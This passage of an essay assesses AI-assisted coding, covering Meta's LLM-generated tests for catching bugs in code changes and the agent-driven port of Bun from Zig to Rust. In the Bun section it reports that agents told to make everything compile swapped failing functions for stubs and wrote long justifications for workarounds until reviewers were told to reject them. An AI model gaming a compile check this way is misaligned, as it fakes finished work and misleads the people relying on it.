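The system generates tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. In the more successful of its two methods, a language model infers what the engineer meant to do and lists bugs that the change could introduce. The system then plants each bug in the old code, writes a test that detects it, and runs these tests on the engineer's actual change.

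A failure does not prove there is a bug. In a translation, any difference from the original is an error, but most changes to software are meant to alter its behaviour. Meta's system therefore combines fixed rules with several language models to estimate whether each difference was intended, and people review the most suspicious ones. In the deployment that Becker and colleagues describe, the team then asked the engineer a simple question, such as whether an expression that used to be true should now be false.

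Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests, from this system and from simpler methods. Only 231 passed on the old version of the code and failed on the new one. Knowing about the change helped, since 6.4% of the tests from the method above fell into this group, compared with 0.8% from a similar method that saw only the old code. The team contacted engineers about 41 changes, and eight had bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

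These are real bugs that the engineers had not noticed when they submitted their code, so the system was clearly useful. But eight confirmed bugs from 41 messages is not an error rate for Meta's code, because a separate model had already selected the riskiest changes and the team sent messages only about the most suspicious results. Nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed, or, without a group of similar changes that skipped the tests, how many of the eight a later check would have caught. The counts do not separate code written by people from code written by models, so they give no evidence about the effect of optimising a generator for compilation.

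### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 Claude agents at a time to move it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is an insider's account, but he is frank about mistakes.

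The agents first translated 535,496 lines of Zig, one file at a time, without compiling anything. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents began fixing them. Because they had been told to get every part of the program to compile, they started replacing functions that had errors with stubs and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

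A compile reward can encourage the same shortcut, but here a loosely worded instruction was enough to produce it. Sumner noticed it because people and other agents were reading the code.

Compilation was only an intermediate goal. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the Rust version only after it had passed the full suite on six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. Figures are available for three of those platforms, and on each the suite made more than a million individual checks. Two agents also reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught several bugs in code that compiled, including one in which the program freed memory while a C library was still using it.

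Even so, by early July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected_index);
```

In Zig, the equivalent check is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file. Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, including the code that added the file. Without that file, automatic page reloading broke for some projects. The debug version worked correctly, so testing only that version could not have found the bug.

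Another regression came from a leftover placeholder. A table of file names grew in blocks of 64 entries instead of 2,048, and a comment beside the number described it as temporary. This lowered the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The code had compiled and passed the whole test suite, and reviewers had not caught the placeholder.

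Pressure to compile probably didn't cause the first example, since an agent that translated the line literally would make that mistake on its first attempt. Sumner attributes most of the regressions to such differences between the languages, so fixing compile errors probably caused few of the known regressions.

The figure of 19 is also out of date. Users could try a preview of the Rust version in July, and Sumner and four colleagues announced its first stable release on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (2026). Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) in September list 202 fixed issues, and those for *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) in October list another 166. These totals do not separate bugs the port introduced from older ones, so they can't be used to update the count.

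Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to it in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in an installed copy in July. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. This evidence is limited, since one application uses only part of what Bun offers.

Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran the same script on the old and new versions. On the old one, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing. On the new one, it stayed below about 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds. This is a proper paired comparison, but Prisma chose the script because the old version was known to fail on it, so the test can reveal an improvement but not a regression.

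The same problem affects the most favourable summary of the port, that it introduced 19 bugs while the new version fixed 128 old ones. Users had years to find the old bugs and only weeks to find the new ones. Some of the fixes also came from work done after the translation, such as better tools for detecting memory leaks.

Before the stable release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeated delays and more than 5,000 open proposals for changes. These complaints concern how the project was run and are not evidence that the translation was wrong. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could repeat the process if they have an engineer who knows the code well and an extremely robust test suite. Few projects have a suite as thorough as Bun's, and even that suite missed at least 19 regressions.

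The Bun port shows that agents told to make code compile can resort to stubs, and that reviewers can stop them. There is no way to tell whether the compile-first approach left more errors in the finished program than another approach would have, because nobody has ported Bun a second time, either by hand or with agents that ran the tests from the start. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, but nobody knows how many regressions they would have introduced.
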